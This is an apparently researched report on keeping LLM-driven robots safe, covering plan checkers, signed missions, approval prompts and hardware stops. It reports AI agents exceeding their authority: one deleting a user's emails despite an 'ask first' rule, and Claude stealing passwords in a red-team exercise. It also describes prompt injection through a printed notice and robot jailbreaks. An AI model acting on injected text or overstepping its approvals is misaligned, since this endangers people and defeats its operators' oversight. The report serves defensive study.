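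Claude stayed involved in a second task, tuning the laser's twelve feedback settings to reduce noise. It tried about 12,500 combinations. When one made the laser lose its lock, the system detected this and restored the previous settings. Trial and error is much safer when the system can undo a bad attempt, which a robot arm often can't do.

Other pilot projects also kept the agent involved during experiments. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras on three computers, and ran experiments about three times faster than before. At the University of Washington, an agent monitors a DNA-copying reaction so that it can be stopped at the right moment. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude responded to errors in a protein test by retrying in the same well, which stirred up more bubbles, according to noze. Researchers had to explain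 to it that the errors came from foam, not software. Each retry could be a valid command within the device's limits and still make the problem worse.

### What the owner gives up

No experiment described here gave one agent the same robot tasks with and without a shell, so nobody can yet say how much flexibility an agent loses without one. The robot results do show that an agent can still do a lot with a short list of commands. Models used little more than speeds, navigation goals and sensor readings to patrol, report their heading and improvise dances. QuEra's agent tried thousands of settings within fixed limits and produced a better controller than the engineers' earlier script.

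The larger loss from limiting an agent's commands is the ability to connect new machines. Cardenas and colleagues needed only 10 to 15 minutes to configure ROSClaw for another robot, but the robot already had working ROS 2 software. MHS has a similar requirement. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some existing equipment can't connect because it has no programming interface. Carnegie Mellon's plate reader was one such device, and the team had to operate it through the windows and buttons on its screen. Writing the drivers and the software to coordinate the instruments took about eight hours. A person, or an agent with broad access, has to do this work before an agent can use "read" and "write".

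The owner must also choose how much the listed commands allow. A narrow command such as "drive one metre" is easy to check but useless for a dance, while "publish any speed up to the limit" permits the dance along with many movements that nobody intended. For the small wheeled robot, a reasonable start would be to allow short drives at up to 0.2 metres per second, turns, photographs, battery readings and a stop command. If the owner later wants the robot to follow a cat, they can test a "follow" command and add it to the list. This is slower than letting the agent improvise, but it keeps the set of movements known. Limiting the commands still leaves open whether the agent should follow the cat into a neighbour's garden, which depends on its authority over the whole task.

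Unforeseen faults remain the best argument for giving an agent a shell, but an agent can help with them without one. Automata (2026), a maker of laboratory automation, describes a robot arm that doesn't find a rack of tubes in its expected place. Automata's software requests a diagnosis and a remedy from Claude, then assesses the remedy and replans the run before carrying it out. The wheeled robot's agent could similarly read an error message after a firmware update and send the owner a corrected driver as text, though the robot would stand still until the owner installed it.

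## How are plans checked for safety and authority before they run?

A robot can do something safe that nobody authorised. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital delivery robot. An operator tells it to take a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The language model treats the notice as a new instruction and plans a route to Station 103. The robot would drive along a public corridor at a normal speed and hit nobody, so a check for collisions and speed would approve the plan. But the operator authorised a delivery to Station 101, and the notice has no authority to change the destination.

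An authorised plan can also be unsafe. For example, a delivery to Station 101 may be unsafe if the only route crosses a floor that someone has just mopped. Plans therefore need separate checks for safety and authority.

Chepuri and Srivastava call the hospital case "safety-compliant mission hijacking". An attacker could use the same method to swap the package for a similar one, send the robot into a private office, or get it to record video "for verification".

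### Turning safety rules into a plan check

Whether a movement is safe usually depends on the surroundings, so RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, developed, derives its constraints from the robot's current map:

1. Before the robot starts, its designer writes a few general rules and lists the robot's functions, such as "go to" and "inspect". The researchers used three rules: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.
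2. As the robot moves, other software maintains a map of places, objects and the paths between them.
3. A second language model applies each rule to this map and writes constraints, such as "never go to region 4" if a person is standing there. It never sees the user's messages, so a jailbreak in the chat can't reach it directly.
4. Ordinary code joins the constraints into one formula, φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and". The formula is in temporal logic, which can express conditions on the order of events, such as "never" or "not until".
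5. The code goes through the proposed plan step by step. If the plan satisfies the formula, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with one that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the last two steps always produce a plan that satisfies the constraints, but the proof doesn't cover the model's work in step 3. In their tests, most failures occurred because the model missed a constraint, for example when it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

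The tests used the seven harmful tasks from the RoboPAIR jailbreak study, each worded ten ways and run in three kinds of simulated surroundings. Under RoboPAIR's attacks, the robot's GPT-4o planner produced and carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see the guard's internal state. On a real wheeled Jackal robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. Ten safe tasks still succeeded every time with RoboGuard on, in simulation and on the real robot.

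The second model also needs to reason step by step before it writes the constraints. Without this reasoning, attacks in the simulated office building succeeded 12.8% of the time instead of 4.3%.

### Tests by other researchers

A fair test of a guard has to include legitimate tasks as well as attacks, because a guard that refused every request would stop every attack. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) pair a harmful request with a harmless one for the same scene, such as smashing a water bottle on the counter and putting it in a drawer. They note that RoboGuard depends on its map and on rules written in advance, and that it sometimes translates instructions into plans incorrectly.

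*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guards on a simulated household robot with 300 unsafe instructions and five kinds of attack. The dangers included fire, electric shock and poisoning. Without a guard, the robot caused the intended harm in 47.7% of episodes. With RoboGuard, it did so in 23.9%, and episodes took 2.77 times as long.

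RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the episodes. That can't fully explain a drop of 24 percentage points, so some of the improvement must have another cause, such as a difference in how the guarded robot ran. The result is also far from the 2.3% in RoboGuard's own tests, probably because the original rules and map suited a robot that drives around and inspects things, while household tasks involve dangers such as putting metal in a microwave.

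No single guard was best at all three of preventing harm, allowing safe tasks and running quickly. Adding the robot's camera picture also made guards worse at detecting attacks. EMBGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe requests, missed 33.1% of attacks when given only the instruction and 64.1% when also given the picture.

### Contracts for each task

SafeGate starts earlier, with the user's request. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses a language model to look for hazards arising from the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. The model checks for risks of physical injury and psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers that appear only later, such as a box left where someone could trip over it. It also lists important information it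 lacks.

Ordinary code then matches each hazard with a template that people have written and makes one of three decisions. It rejects a request if a severe hazard can't be prevented, as with throwing a knife at someone. It defers to a person if an important fact is missing or no template fits. Otherwise, it authorises the task and combines the matching templates into a contract. For carrying hot coffee, a contract might contain:

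- *Invariant*, a condition that must always hold: the lid stays on the cup.
- *Guard*, a precondition for one action: before the robot hands over the cup, an adult is there to take it.
- *Abort condition*, which stops the task: someone steps into the robot's path.

The planner receives the contract before it writes the plan. Other code then simulates the plan symbolically, tracking facts such as where the cup is and which doors are open, and checks whether any step would break the contract. If repeated repairs fail, SafeGate rejects the task.

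Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with other systems on 230 written commands, some safe, some unsafe and some ambiguous. The other systems included SELP, another framework that checks plans against constraints, and GPT-4o used alone with a safety prompt.

| System | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% |
| SELP | 26.0% | 85.5% |
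| RoboGuard | 39.0% | 74.7% |

GPT-4o stopped unsafe commands just as well as SafeGate, but it asked for clarification about nearly half of the safe ones, including ordinary requests such as fetching a towel. SafeGate let more of the safe commands through. The test had 100 unsafe commands, so a system that accepted none of them could still have a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%. The team that built SafeGate also wrote the benchmark, which may favour their system.

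SafeGate asked about only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. Obi and colleagues argue that SafeGate could resolve some of the rest by reasoning, but a robot that doesn't know what is in a bottle should usually ask before giving it to someone. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) criticises existing robot gates for setting their thresholds without considering the consequences of each kind of error. A needless question about a towel wastes a few seconds, while a wrong guess about medicine could injure someone, so a robot should need more certainty before it acts on a command involving medicine.

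The 230 commands tested only the decision to accept, question or reject a request. In another 30 simulated scenarios, SafeGate blocked every task and RoboGuard allowed 28, but all 30 were hazardous, so the test didn't measure how often either system blocks legitimate tasks. Obi and colleagues also ran the contracts on a real robot but reported no success rates. SafeGate's monitor checks the contract only before and after each action, so it can't interrupt a long drive.

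### Checks that continue during the task

A plan that is safe when the robot starts can become unsafe later. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a separate program between the agent and the robot for the whole task, an approach it calls runtime governance. Each skill has a description of its preconditions, required permissions, risk level and ways to undo it. The program first checks whether the agent may use the skill at all, then checks the particular request. It can allow the request, deny it, send it to a person or modify it, for example by lowering the speed.

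While the robot acts, a monitor compares its force, speed and position with the policy. The monitor can pause the robot if someone enters the work area. A recovery program then retries the action, returns the robot to an earlier safe position or hands control to a person.

Qin and colleagues tested the design on a simulated robot arm with a wheeled base. The design stopped 96.2% of unauthorised requests and rejected no legitimate ones. The simulated rules separated permitted from forbidden actions very clearly, which made false rejections easier to avoid, and Qin and colleagues expect some in real use.

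The watcher detected 61.3% of the problems that arose during a task, and unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without a watcher. The researchers set the simulated watcher's chance of noticing each problem, at 60% on average, so the 61.3% mostly reflects that choice rather than how well a real sensor would work. The watcher detected people nearby only 24.8% of the time because it looked for them only in the setting meant for shared spaces. An owner who chose the wrong setting would lose this protection even if every sensor worked.

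Qin and colleagues built a copy of RoboGuard, which detected none of the problems that arose during a task. This test is somewhat unfair to the original, which updated its constraints when a real Jackal robot found a person. However, RoboGuard checks plans and does not monitor the force or speed of a movement in progress.

If the governance program crashes, the design stops all actions, which is sensible for an arm on a table but dangerous for a drone in flight. Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can avoid the checks, assuming the robot accepts commands only from this program. That assumption fails on the small wheeled robot if the agent can still reach the motor port through a shell.

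### A signed mission

None of these safety checks would necessarily keep the medicine from going to Station 103. A designer could write a rule for this delivery, but the next delivery would need another. AuthGuard-R instead has the operator approve a separate set of permissions, called a mission, for each task:

1. Software turns the request into a form that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places, numerical limits and expiry time. A language model may help fill it in, but a missing or ambiguous entry, such as "the office" in a building with several, goes back to the operator.
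2. The operator confirms the form and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check this digital signature, and changing even one entry makes it invalid.
3. The planner proposes an action. Ordinary code converts it to a standard form with the type of action, object, starting place, destination, tool and numerical values, and records where the information came from.
4. The authorisation gate checks the signature, the expiry time and the robot's identity, and confirms that nobody has cancelled or already completed the mission. It then compares the action with the permissions.
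5. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is safe in the current surroundings.
6. The robot acts only if both gates accept. The authorisation gate logs its decision and links each entry mathematically to the previous one, so that later changes are detectable.

For a mission *M*, let Π(*M*, *s*, *t*) be the set of actions that the operator has authorised when the robot and its surroundings are in state *s* at time *t*. The authorisation gate accepts an action *a* only if

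*a* ∈ Π(*M*, *s*, *t*),

where ∈ means "belongs to". If *S*(*s*, *a*) = 1 means that the action is safe in that state, the full condition for carrying it out is

*a* ∈ Π(*M*, *s*, *t*) and *S*(*s*, *a*) = 1.

The state and time matter because permissions can change during a task. The robot is allowed to pick up the medicine at the pharmacy, but not to pick it up again after delivering it. By 14:31 the mission has expired, so even the trip to Station 101 needs a new authorisation.

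Signing also prevents someone from reusing a mission on another robot. This matters because the same command, such as "move object", can do much more damage on an industrial arm than on a small service robot. For riskier actions, such as entering a restricted area, the mission can require a supervisor's approval as well as the operator's.

### Which source may change what

The third step attaches a provenance label to each piece of information. A policy then specifies what each source may affect:

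| Source | Permitted effect |
|---|---|
| Operator, with a valid signature | Create or change the mission |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve exceptional or risky actions |
| Trusted position and obstacle software | Update where the robot is and what blocks it |
| Text in camera pictures, nearby speech, web pages | Describe the situation |
| The language model | Propose actions |

Each entry in a prompt has its own label, so the operator's destination, text from a sign and the model's own explanation can appear together without having the same authority. The notice in the corridor may lead the model to propose Station 103, but the gate compares that proposal with the signed destination and rejects it, however official the notice looks.

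Provenance labels only determine who may change the mission. They don't establish whether the information is true, because an operator can enter the wrong room and a stranger's sign can be correct.

### The attack trials

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 physically safe but unauthorised actions and seven legitimate ones. A safety gate alone accepted all 18. With both gates, the system rejected only the 11 unauthorised actions. The safety gate was a simple baseline of their own, not RoboGuard or SafeGate.

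They then ran 240 trials in which Claude Haiku 4.5 or the small open model Qwen2.5 7B planned a robot's actions. The attack text arrived as a printed note, camera text or a speech transcript. Its wording followed a fixed pattern in half of the trials, and in the other half a second copy of the model rewrote it after seeing the planner's response.

| Planner | Attack text | Planner followed the attack | Gate rejected the action |
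|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The planners proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate rejected all of them. Claude resisted most attacks, but in all ten trials where the fixed text contained a request for a different object, it chose that object. An owner who relied on the model's judgement would therefore have had protection that varied with the model and the request.

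The perfect score is not very surprising, because once the code has recorded the destination as Station 103, comparing it with Station 101 always gives the same result. The trials show that the gate worked as designed on these attacks and that real models do propose such actions. Neither model obeyed an instruction to turn on a forbidden tool or sensor, so only one action, written by hand, tested the gate against that attack.

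Chepuri and Srivastava checked proposed actions as data, without a simulator, ROS 2 or a moving robot. The test program also assigned the provenance labels itself. A real system would have the harder task of keeping the labels correct as information passed through cameras, stored memory and summaries. The test included only seven legitimate actions, too few to estimate how often the gate would obstruct ordinary work.

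### When the policy is wrong

The authorisation gate accepted one action it should have rejected. In an early run, the planner proposed returning to base, which the researchers had meant to allow only when the battery was low. The signature worked correctly, but they had left that condition out of the mission, so the gate let the action through. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

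Somebody therefore has to write and test these policies. Qin and colleagues suggest that robotics engineers and safety officers write the first version, partly from existing safety standards, and improve it using logs of rejected actions and failures. A hospital may have such people, but the owner of a home robot usually has to use a template from the manufacturer or a draft by the agent. An agent's draft needs particular care because a hidden instruction could influence the permissions before the owner signs them.

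A mission that is too broad gives little protection. If the owner permits the wheeled robot to go anywhere and use its camera for a year, a hijacked agent can drive it through the bedrooms without exceeding its authority. A mission for following the cat could instead limit the robot to the ground floor, forbid recording and expire after ten minutes. The robot would then have to stop at the back door. Narrow missions take more of the owner's time, since the owner must sign a new one whenever a harmless detail changes.

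Both gates also depend on accurate data about objects and locations. Suppose the operator authorises a red container and the camera software labels a blue one as red. The authorisation gate accepts the blue container because its label matches the signed mission, and the safety gate accepts it if it is safe to lift. Similarly, if the robot's position software confuses Rooms 101 and 103, the robot can deliver to the wrong room and record the delivery as correct.

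A second gate doesn't help with such errors if it uses the same camera label or map as the first. For medicine, the robot could scan barcodes on the package and at the station, which would give the gate evidence independent of the camera's object recognition. RoboGuard has the same weakness because it can't write a constraint about a person missing from its map.

### When the notice is true

Even if Station 101 really is closed, AuthGuard-R rejects the trip to Station 103, because the notice can't change the destination. The robot can report the notice to the operator, who can check it and sign a new mission that replaces the old one. The gate then accepts Station 103. This keeps the decision with someone who has the authority to make it, but delays the medicine until that person responds.

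The operator can avoid some delays by signing alternatives in advance, for example Station 101 or Station 103. A false notice could still send the robot to the less suitable station, but not anywhere else. This is reasonable if staff at both stations can take care of the medicine, but not if the package is for a particular patient.

An attacker can also exploit the delay. A false notice that Station 101 is closed might make the planner propose Station 103 repeatedly. The gate would reject it each time, and the robot would never deliver anything. AuthGuard-R prevents delivery to the wrong station but doesn't guarantee that the delivery gets made. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe place or asking for help, so that the robot can get out of the way while someone sorts out the mission.

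## When does asking a person to confirm help?

When a plan check can't settle a question, such as whether a notice on a door is true, a person has to decide. Asking helps only if the person can tell a good action from a bad one and the machine waits for the answer.

| Design | What the person sees | What enforces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every command | Each command before it runs | The runtime, which holds the command until the person answers |
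| Approve a class of commands once | The first command of its kind, or a rule to set in advance | The runtime, which compares later commands with the saved rule |
| Approve a whole plan | A list of steps or a preview | Code that compares each action with the plan; without it, only the model's cooperation |
| Approve only high-risk actions | Actions that fixed rules neither allow nor forbid | The runtime, which sorts each action before it runs |
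| Require two people | The same request, on two accounts | A gate that checks both identities |
| Let a second model choose | Whatever that model refers to a person | The runtime, which applies the model's decision |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. For a small wheeled robot, the gate might block it from using the stairs, let it take photographs and ask before it leaves the room.

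Risky commands are harder to identify when they move a machine than when they change files. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, summarise a proposed defence that compares commands with more than 55 risk patterns. A pattern can recognise a command that erases a disk, but the wording of a movement command may not reveal its danger, so the check also needs the robot's position.

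### "Ask first" as an instruction

An owner can write "ask before you move" in the prompt, but then the model decides whether to ask. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails had a similar instruction. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 could hold an action until a person approved it. But five of the 14 policy mechanisms they examined relied on the model to obey written rules, which they consider "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

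With enforced confirmation, the runtime doesn't run a command until a person confirms it, whatever the model writes. The runtime can enforce prohibitions in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a deny rule in Claude Code blocks matching actions in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

The prompt also has to come before anything runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws in which Claude Code ran code from a project folder before asking the user whether to trust it. A robot driver that briefly turns the wheels when it loads would cause a similar problem if the runtime loaded it before asking.

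### OpenClaw's approval settings

OpenClaw can require confirmation before it runs shell commands, but the owner has to turn this on. In the November 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the default for the gateway's computer and attached devices is "full" security with "ask" off, so commands run without an ordinary approval prompt. The default security setting for a sandbox is "deny". The May edition called the no-prompt setup "YOLO mode" and also named it as the default.

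OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five choices:

- *Deny* blocks all shell commands on the host.
- *Allowlist* runs listed commands and blocks the others without asking.
- *Ask* runs listed commands and asks a person about the others.
- *Auto* runs listed commands and has a model review most of the others. The reviewer can allow a low- or medium-risk command once, refuse it with a reason, or refer it to a person. On the gateway, three refusals in a row also go to a person.
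- *Full* runs commands without ordinary prompts.

OpenClaw recommends *auto* for coding agents that need access to the host, so its default is looser than its own advice.

When OpenClaw asks for approval, its Mac app shows the full command and the folder and computer where it will run. The owner can allow the command once, refuse it or, where the policy permits, always allow that exact command in that folder. OpenClaw ties the approval to the command and tries to tie it to the script file too, to stop an agent from getting approval for a harmless script and then replacing it. If the prompt times out or no approval app is available, OpenClaw refuses the command by default.

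These approvals cover shell commands, not calls to a robot plugin's own movement tool, so the plugin needs its own confirmation step. An agent that controls the screen might also press the approval button itself. OpenClaw's Mac app blocks the agent's native mouse and keyboard input while an approval is pending, but it doesn't block browser automation. OpenClaw advises against combining approval prompts with unrestricted computer use for a model the owner doesn't trust.

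### Do people read the prompts?

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a person who has approved hundreds of safe commands may stop reading the prompts, which is called approval fatigue.

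Anthropic tested whether people stop dangerous commands when asked to confirm them. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, one confirmation prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% did so early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since few testers stopped the command even early on. The testers were working in a special test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects.

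If two approvers each independently stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would stop about 25% (1 − 0.864²), so most would still get through. The share stopped could be lower in practice, because the second person may rely on the first. Two approvers make more sense for a rare decision, such as raising an industrial arm's speed limit, where each has time to examine the request.

Users also avoid prompts by approving too much at once. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which in practice allow almost as much. If the robot's movements all come from Python scripts, one such rule lets the agent make any movement without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found automatic approval in 80. In 31, the prompt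 did not include enough information about what the command would do.

### Everyday decisions

People did better with short sessions and plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

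| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model, which refers some actions to the person | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Asking at the right moment therefore didn't ensure that they refused. Some participants may have liked the extra help, since 84% to 100% of those asked in each group approved an unrequested call to the airport.

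Standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide in advance. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Most of the unrequested actions in this group went ahead because the participant approved them when asked. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the groups were not fully random. The difference from approving every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the model-review group was not.

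### What the prompt should show

An action can look harmless when the danger comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send this report to the auditor, and the file name and recipient both look correct.

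Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
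| The same facts with their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined consequence probably helped too, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had more reason to be suspicious than the owner of a robot that usually behaves well.

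If the wheeled robot approaches the stairs one metre at a time and each move needs confirmation, every prompt looks the same. A better final prompt would include the fact that this move will take the robot to the edge. Hossain and colleagues take such facts from a recorder outside the agent, because a hijacked agent could describe the action misleadingly.

People also seem to scrutinise plans more than individual commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of proposed plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users may have rejected many of those plans because they preferred another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they detect danger. But a plan shows what the agent is trying to do, which a single command often doesn't.

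### Reducing the number of prompts

A sandbox can reduce prompts because the agent needs permission only for actions outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's own use of Claude Code. The operating system still limits the commands that run without a prompt.

In auto mode, a second model reviews each action that simpler rules haven't already allowed. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one then reasons about whether to block them. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This makes the model less likely to approve an action because of misleading text from the agent or a malicious web page.

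In Anthropic's first published tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

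In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Anthropic designed both the product and the comparison, and the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous. Auto mode still missed 7% of artificial attacks after the British company Apollo Research had used them to help test and strengthen it.

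Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Its evidence supports replacing routine approval clicks, but not replacing careful review of a few important decisions.

Claude Code's reviewer also doesn't receive tool results, which on a robot usually include the camera pictures and distance readings. It could detect that a drive to the bedroom doesn't match a request to go to the kitchen, but not that a child is sitting in the hallway.

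### Approving movements

Anthropic says confirmation prompts suited Claude Code's first users because most were developers who could read shell commands. It doesn't expect ordinary office workers to be able to do this, so it made its Cowork product run commands inside a virtual machine. Robot owners have the same problem. Most can judge "go to the kitchen at 0.2 metres per second", but very few could find a wrong sign or a missing stop condition in a page of generated motor code. Even a robotics engineer may need to run the code to find the error.

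The owner should therefore approve the destination, the speed and what the robot may touch, and separate code should keep the movement within those limits. This also reduces the number of decisions, since a 12-metre trip needs 12 approvals if the owner approves each one-metre command, but only one if the owner approves a trip to a named room. OpenClaw can add a short summary of an action's effects to an approval request, but the documented types of summary cover messages, payments and public posts, not movements.

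The robot also has to stand still while it waits for a person to confirm. If it kept moving at 0.2 metres per second, it would travel between 3.3 and 7.7 metres before the answer came, based on the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, so a stop command should never need confirmation.

### Approving from somewhere else

OpenClaw can send approval requests to chat apps such as Slack, Discord and Telegram. According to the June 2026 edition of *Exec approvals*, users of the chat service Matrix can choose an emoji to allow a command once, always allow it or refuse it. This is convenient for someone at work, but they may not know what is in front of the robot at home.

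A recent picture helps the owner decide, but the camera may not show a cable behind a wheel or a person about to come through a door. The room can also change after the owner approves. OpenClaw checks the command again before running it, but does not check the room. A driving program could cancel the approval if the robot has moved or if the owner took more than, say, ten seconds to answer. For an arm that works near people, a button beside the machine would be better, because the person pressing it is at least in the same room.

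It also matters who approves. According to OpenClaw, approvals are not a security boundary between users, so two approvals don't prove that two authorised people have agreed. For scheduled jobs, OpenClaw sends approval requests only to its own apps, its control page and other connected approval programs, and refuses immediately if none is connected. In that case, a scheduled shell command that starts a drive at three in the morning would fail if prompts were turned on, but would run under the default settings.

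An authorised person can also approve something harmful in good faith. In a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included stealing passwords. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Asking the same employee to confirm again might not have helped, because the researcher's request appeared to come from a colleague.

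### Previews in simulation

A preview can show a movement that the owner couldn't work out from code. In *SHRIMP* (2026), users watch the robot's plan in a physics simulation, then step through it one action at a time and revise it. *PerceptTwin* (2026) compared how well people could predict whether a plan would succeed from a video of the simulated plan or from views of the robot's three-dimensional map. The video helped most with mistakes in the order of actions. For example, a one-armed robot has to open the fridge before it picks something up, while a person can do these in either order.

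After approval, the robot must perform the movement that the person saw. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that plans the whole movement before anything moves and, once the plan is approved, replays it without planning again. A model reviews the preview in this system, but a person could do the same. The tests took place in a simulator that paused during the review, so the robot was still in its starting position afterwards, but a real room can change while someone is reviewing the preview.

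The preview is also only as accurate as the map and physics behind it. A preview based on the same faulty map as the Project Pilot drone that hit a wall would have shown a clear path through a doorway, and a careful person might have approved it. A simulation with the wrong table height could show a gentle grip where the real arm would press into the table. The owner can reduce this risk by comparing the preview with a current camera picture and making the first real movement slowly.

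### Oversight as a cost

Anthropic and Andon Labs compare robots with coding agents, whose users approved nearly every action at first but gave the agents much more freedom within months. They expect the same to happen with hardware once models become reliable, and warn of "real pressure to treat human oversight as a cost rather than a safeguard". Confirmation does require someone to answer while the machine waits, but physical mistakes are often harder to undo than faulty code.

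Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Supervising a robot this way works only if someone is watching and can stop it in time. An owner who no longer wants to approve each movement therefore needs to stay nearby or accept tighter limits on what the robot may do alone.

For the wheeled robot, the owner could allow short trips on a mapped floor without prompts and require confirmation before it enters a bedroom, records video, runs newly written motor code or drives faster. Driving near the stairs could remain forbidden, since a tired owner might approve it. This would leave only a few prompts on most days, each about something the owner can understand. Removing the other prompts is reasonable only if code outside the agent enforces the limits, because otherwise nothing replaces the owner's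 checks.

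## Which safeguards should the agent be unable to change?

Limits enforced by code outside the agent are only as secure as the computer that runs the code. The last safeguards therefore have to work even when someone else controls the model, the runtime and the whole computer. Feng and colleagues describe a robot's physical layer (its sensors, motors and power supply) as the last line of defence against physical harm, and recommend hardware safeguards in addition to software checks.

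| Safeguard | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired emergency stop | Cuts the motors' power when someone presses a button | Harm that happens before anyone can react, or when nobody is there |
| Safety-rated controller | Stops or slows the machine when its own sensors detect a danger | Dangers that its sensors can't detect or its designer didn't foresee |
| Limits in the motor board's firmware | Cap the speed or force of every command | A slow, permitted movement to the wrong place |
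| Watchdog | Stops or slows the machine when commands cease | Harmful commands that keep arriving |
| Physical barrier | Blocks the machine's path or keeps people out of its reach | Harm on the machine's side of the barrier, or a gate left open |

### How the safeguards work

The simplest emergency stop is a switch in the motors' power line. On larger machines, the button controls a relay, an electrically operated switch that connects the power only while current flows through the button's circuit. Pressing the button interrupts that current and stops the machine, as does a broken wire in the circuit.

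A machine still moves a certain distance after someone notices the danger. If it travels at speed *v*, the person takes *t* seconds to press the button and the machine then slows at a rate *a*, this distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

With a one-second reaction time and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the wheeled robot travels 22 centimetres before stopping from its indoor speed of 0.2 metres per second, but 1.5 metres from its full speed of 1 metre per second. A speed limit therefore makes the emergency stop button much more useful. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them.

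The regulation also requires that releasing an emergency stop only permit a restart, not cause one. A plain switch on the wheeled robot can fail this requirement, because the wheels may turn immediately if the agent is still sending speed commands when the owner closes the switch. A self-holding relay prevents this because it stays open after losing power until someone presses a separate start button.

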